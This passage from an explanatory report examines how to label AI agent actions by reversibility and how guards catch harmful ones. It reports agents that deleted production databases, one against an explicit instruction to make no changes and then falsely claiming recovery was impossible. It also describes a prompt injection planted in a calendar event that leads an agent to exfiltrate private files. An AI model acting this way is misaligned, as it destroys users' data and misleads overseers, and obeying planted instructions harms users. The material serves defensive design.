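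Suppose a company has a customer list and one backup. An agent can safely delete either copy, because the other can replace it, but nobody can restore the list after the agent deletes both.

| What exists before the action | If the agent deletes the original | If the agent deletes the backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both copies | Reversible, by copying the backup | Reversible, by copying the original |
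| Only the original | Irreversible | Nothing to delete |
| Only the backup | Nothing to delete | Irreversible |

In planning, whether an action is reversible depends on the state in which it is taken. Deleting a backup is reversible only while the original exists, so a fixed label on the deletion tool will be wrong in some states. Labelling every deletion irreversible is safer, but the agent then needs approval to delete even a spare copy.

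A conditional rule, such as "reversible while another copy exists", handles the case better. The software has to recheck the condition before each deletion. POLAR's second tier allows such conditions, but it tests a group of proposed actions against the state before any of them has run. If an agent proposed deleting both copies at once, each deletion would meet the condition, and POLAR could approve both.

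An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and the volume's backups with a single request. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A check before each tool call would have shown only one deletion, so the label for that call would have needed to cover everything the hosting company deletes in response. The deletion was irreversible for PocketOS, but the host later recovered the data.

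### Arguments, circumstances and observers

One tool can belong to different classes depending on its inputs. A database tool that accepts any SQL command can read a row or delete a table. Checking whether a command starts with SELECT doesn't reliably identify read-only commands, because a SELECT command can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each tool by its most serious possible effect, and assign a less serious class only to inputs that match a narrow description of a safe use.

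Whether an action is reversible also depends on where it is performed. For closing a browser tab, it depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving, and then used the browser's reopen command. Text in a plain box came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

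Their tests of the version-control system Git found another exception. The usual way to undo a commit restored the files and the project's history, but when the commit completed a merge, Git lost the record that a merge had been in progress. The draft label for that tool had said the agent could restore the earlier state exactly.

Reversibility can also change after the action. Some refunds and cancellations have deadlines, and other people's work can make an undo harmful when it was once safe. In one test, the agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but it also destroyed the new row. If "reversible" means only that the earlier state can be restored, this undo would count as a success.

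Whether an action is reversible can depend as much on who has seen the change as on the data. An agent that puts a candidate's salary in a calendar invitation can delete the invitation, but the guests may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi class an action as irreversible if its purpose is to give information to outsiders. If an action merely triggers a notification, they class it by whether the underlying change is recoverable. Under that rule, moving a meeting could count as reversible even though ten people received a message about it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reviewers could reasonably choose a higher class.

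A useful label therefore needs to include more than the action's reversibility class. miclchen's post proposes also recording how long the action remains reversible, who might see it in the meantime, what else it triggers, and what the reversal costs.

### Reversible does not mean harmless

An agent could switch off the renewal company's service for every customer and switch it on again an hour later. This would restore the configuration exactly, but customers would still have lost an hour of service. Another example from miclchen's post is withdrawing a job offer, which takes the employer one message but does great harm to the candidate and to the employer's own reputation.

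Many irreversible actions are harmless. For example, an agent can't unsend the receipt for a renewal that the customer wanted, but nobody would want it to. A rule that blocks every irreversible action would stop an agent from sending receipts, much as POLAR stopped agents from processing returns.

Most schemes put reading data in the safest class because it changes nothing, but the agent may later include what it read in a message. The Model Context Protocol blog warns about sessions that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. For example, an attacker can plant an instruction in a calendar event, and the agent may follow it by reading private files and sending them to the attacker. Correct labels on the individual tools may not reveal this danger, because it comes from using the tools together.

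Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that classifies actions based on the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that achieved the attacker's goal. The guard would have required approval for all 29 of these actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required it for 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required 1,904 approvals and the simpler rule 1,895.

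All 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain private data. When page visits were counted as ordinary reading, the guard caught the same number as the simpler rule.

### How well models judge reversibility

Writing labels by hand is slow, so developers might ask a language model to judge each action instead. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) tested an early version of this idea by having five models judge the impact of actions in phone apps. Four of the models were more accurate when given a list of the kinds of impact to consider. The models did moderately well with simple categories and poorly with subtle ones, and they often overestimated the impact of minor actions. Current models are far more capable, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

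Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own labels gives a more recent but indirect comparison. For most of a sample of 150 tools, an AI system proposed classes and Sufi approved them in batches. Two tools stayed unrated for lack of evidence. Among the other 148, the approved class matched the draft label for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for 6. The figures don't show which labels were right, because AI also helped write the drafts and Sufi was not an independent judge. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, so the definitions leave considerable room for interpretation. The AI system also made some plain mistakes, such as proposing the "no effect" class for a browser search tool and missing an option that saves the results to a file.

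In July 2025, an AI agent reportedly misclassified its own action as irreversible. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that recovery was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

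Fortune (2025) also reports that the agent had said a rollback wouldn't work, but says Lemkin recovered the data "manually". The two accounts may describe the same recovery, if Lemkin started the rollback himself. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced improvements, including separate databases for development and live use. The source for the agent's statement about rollback is Lemkin's own posts.

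Lemkin could have lost the data a second time if he had believed the agent's mistaken answer and started rebuilding the database by hand. He told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged it. After a suspected loss, a user should look for restore points in the hosting service itself, or ask its staff, before accepting an agent's claim that the data can't be recovered. Developers can help by giving the agent a tool that lists the available restore points, so it doesn't have to answer from memory.
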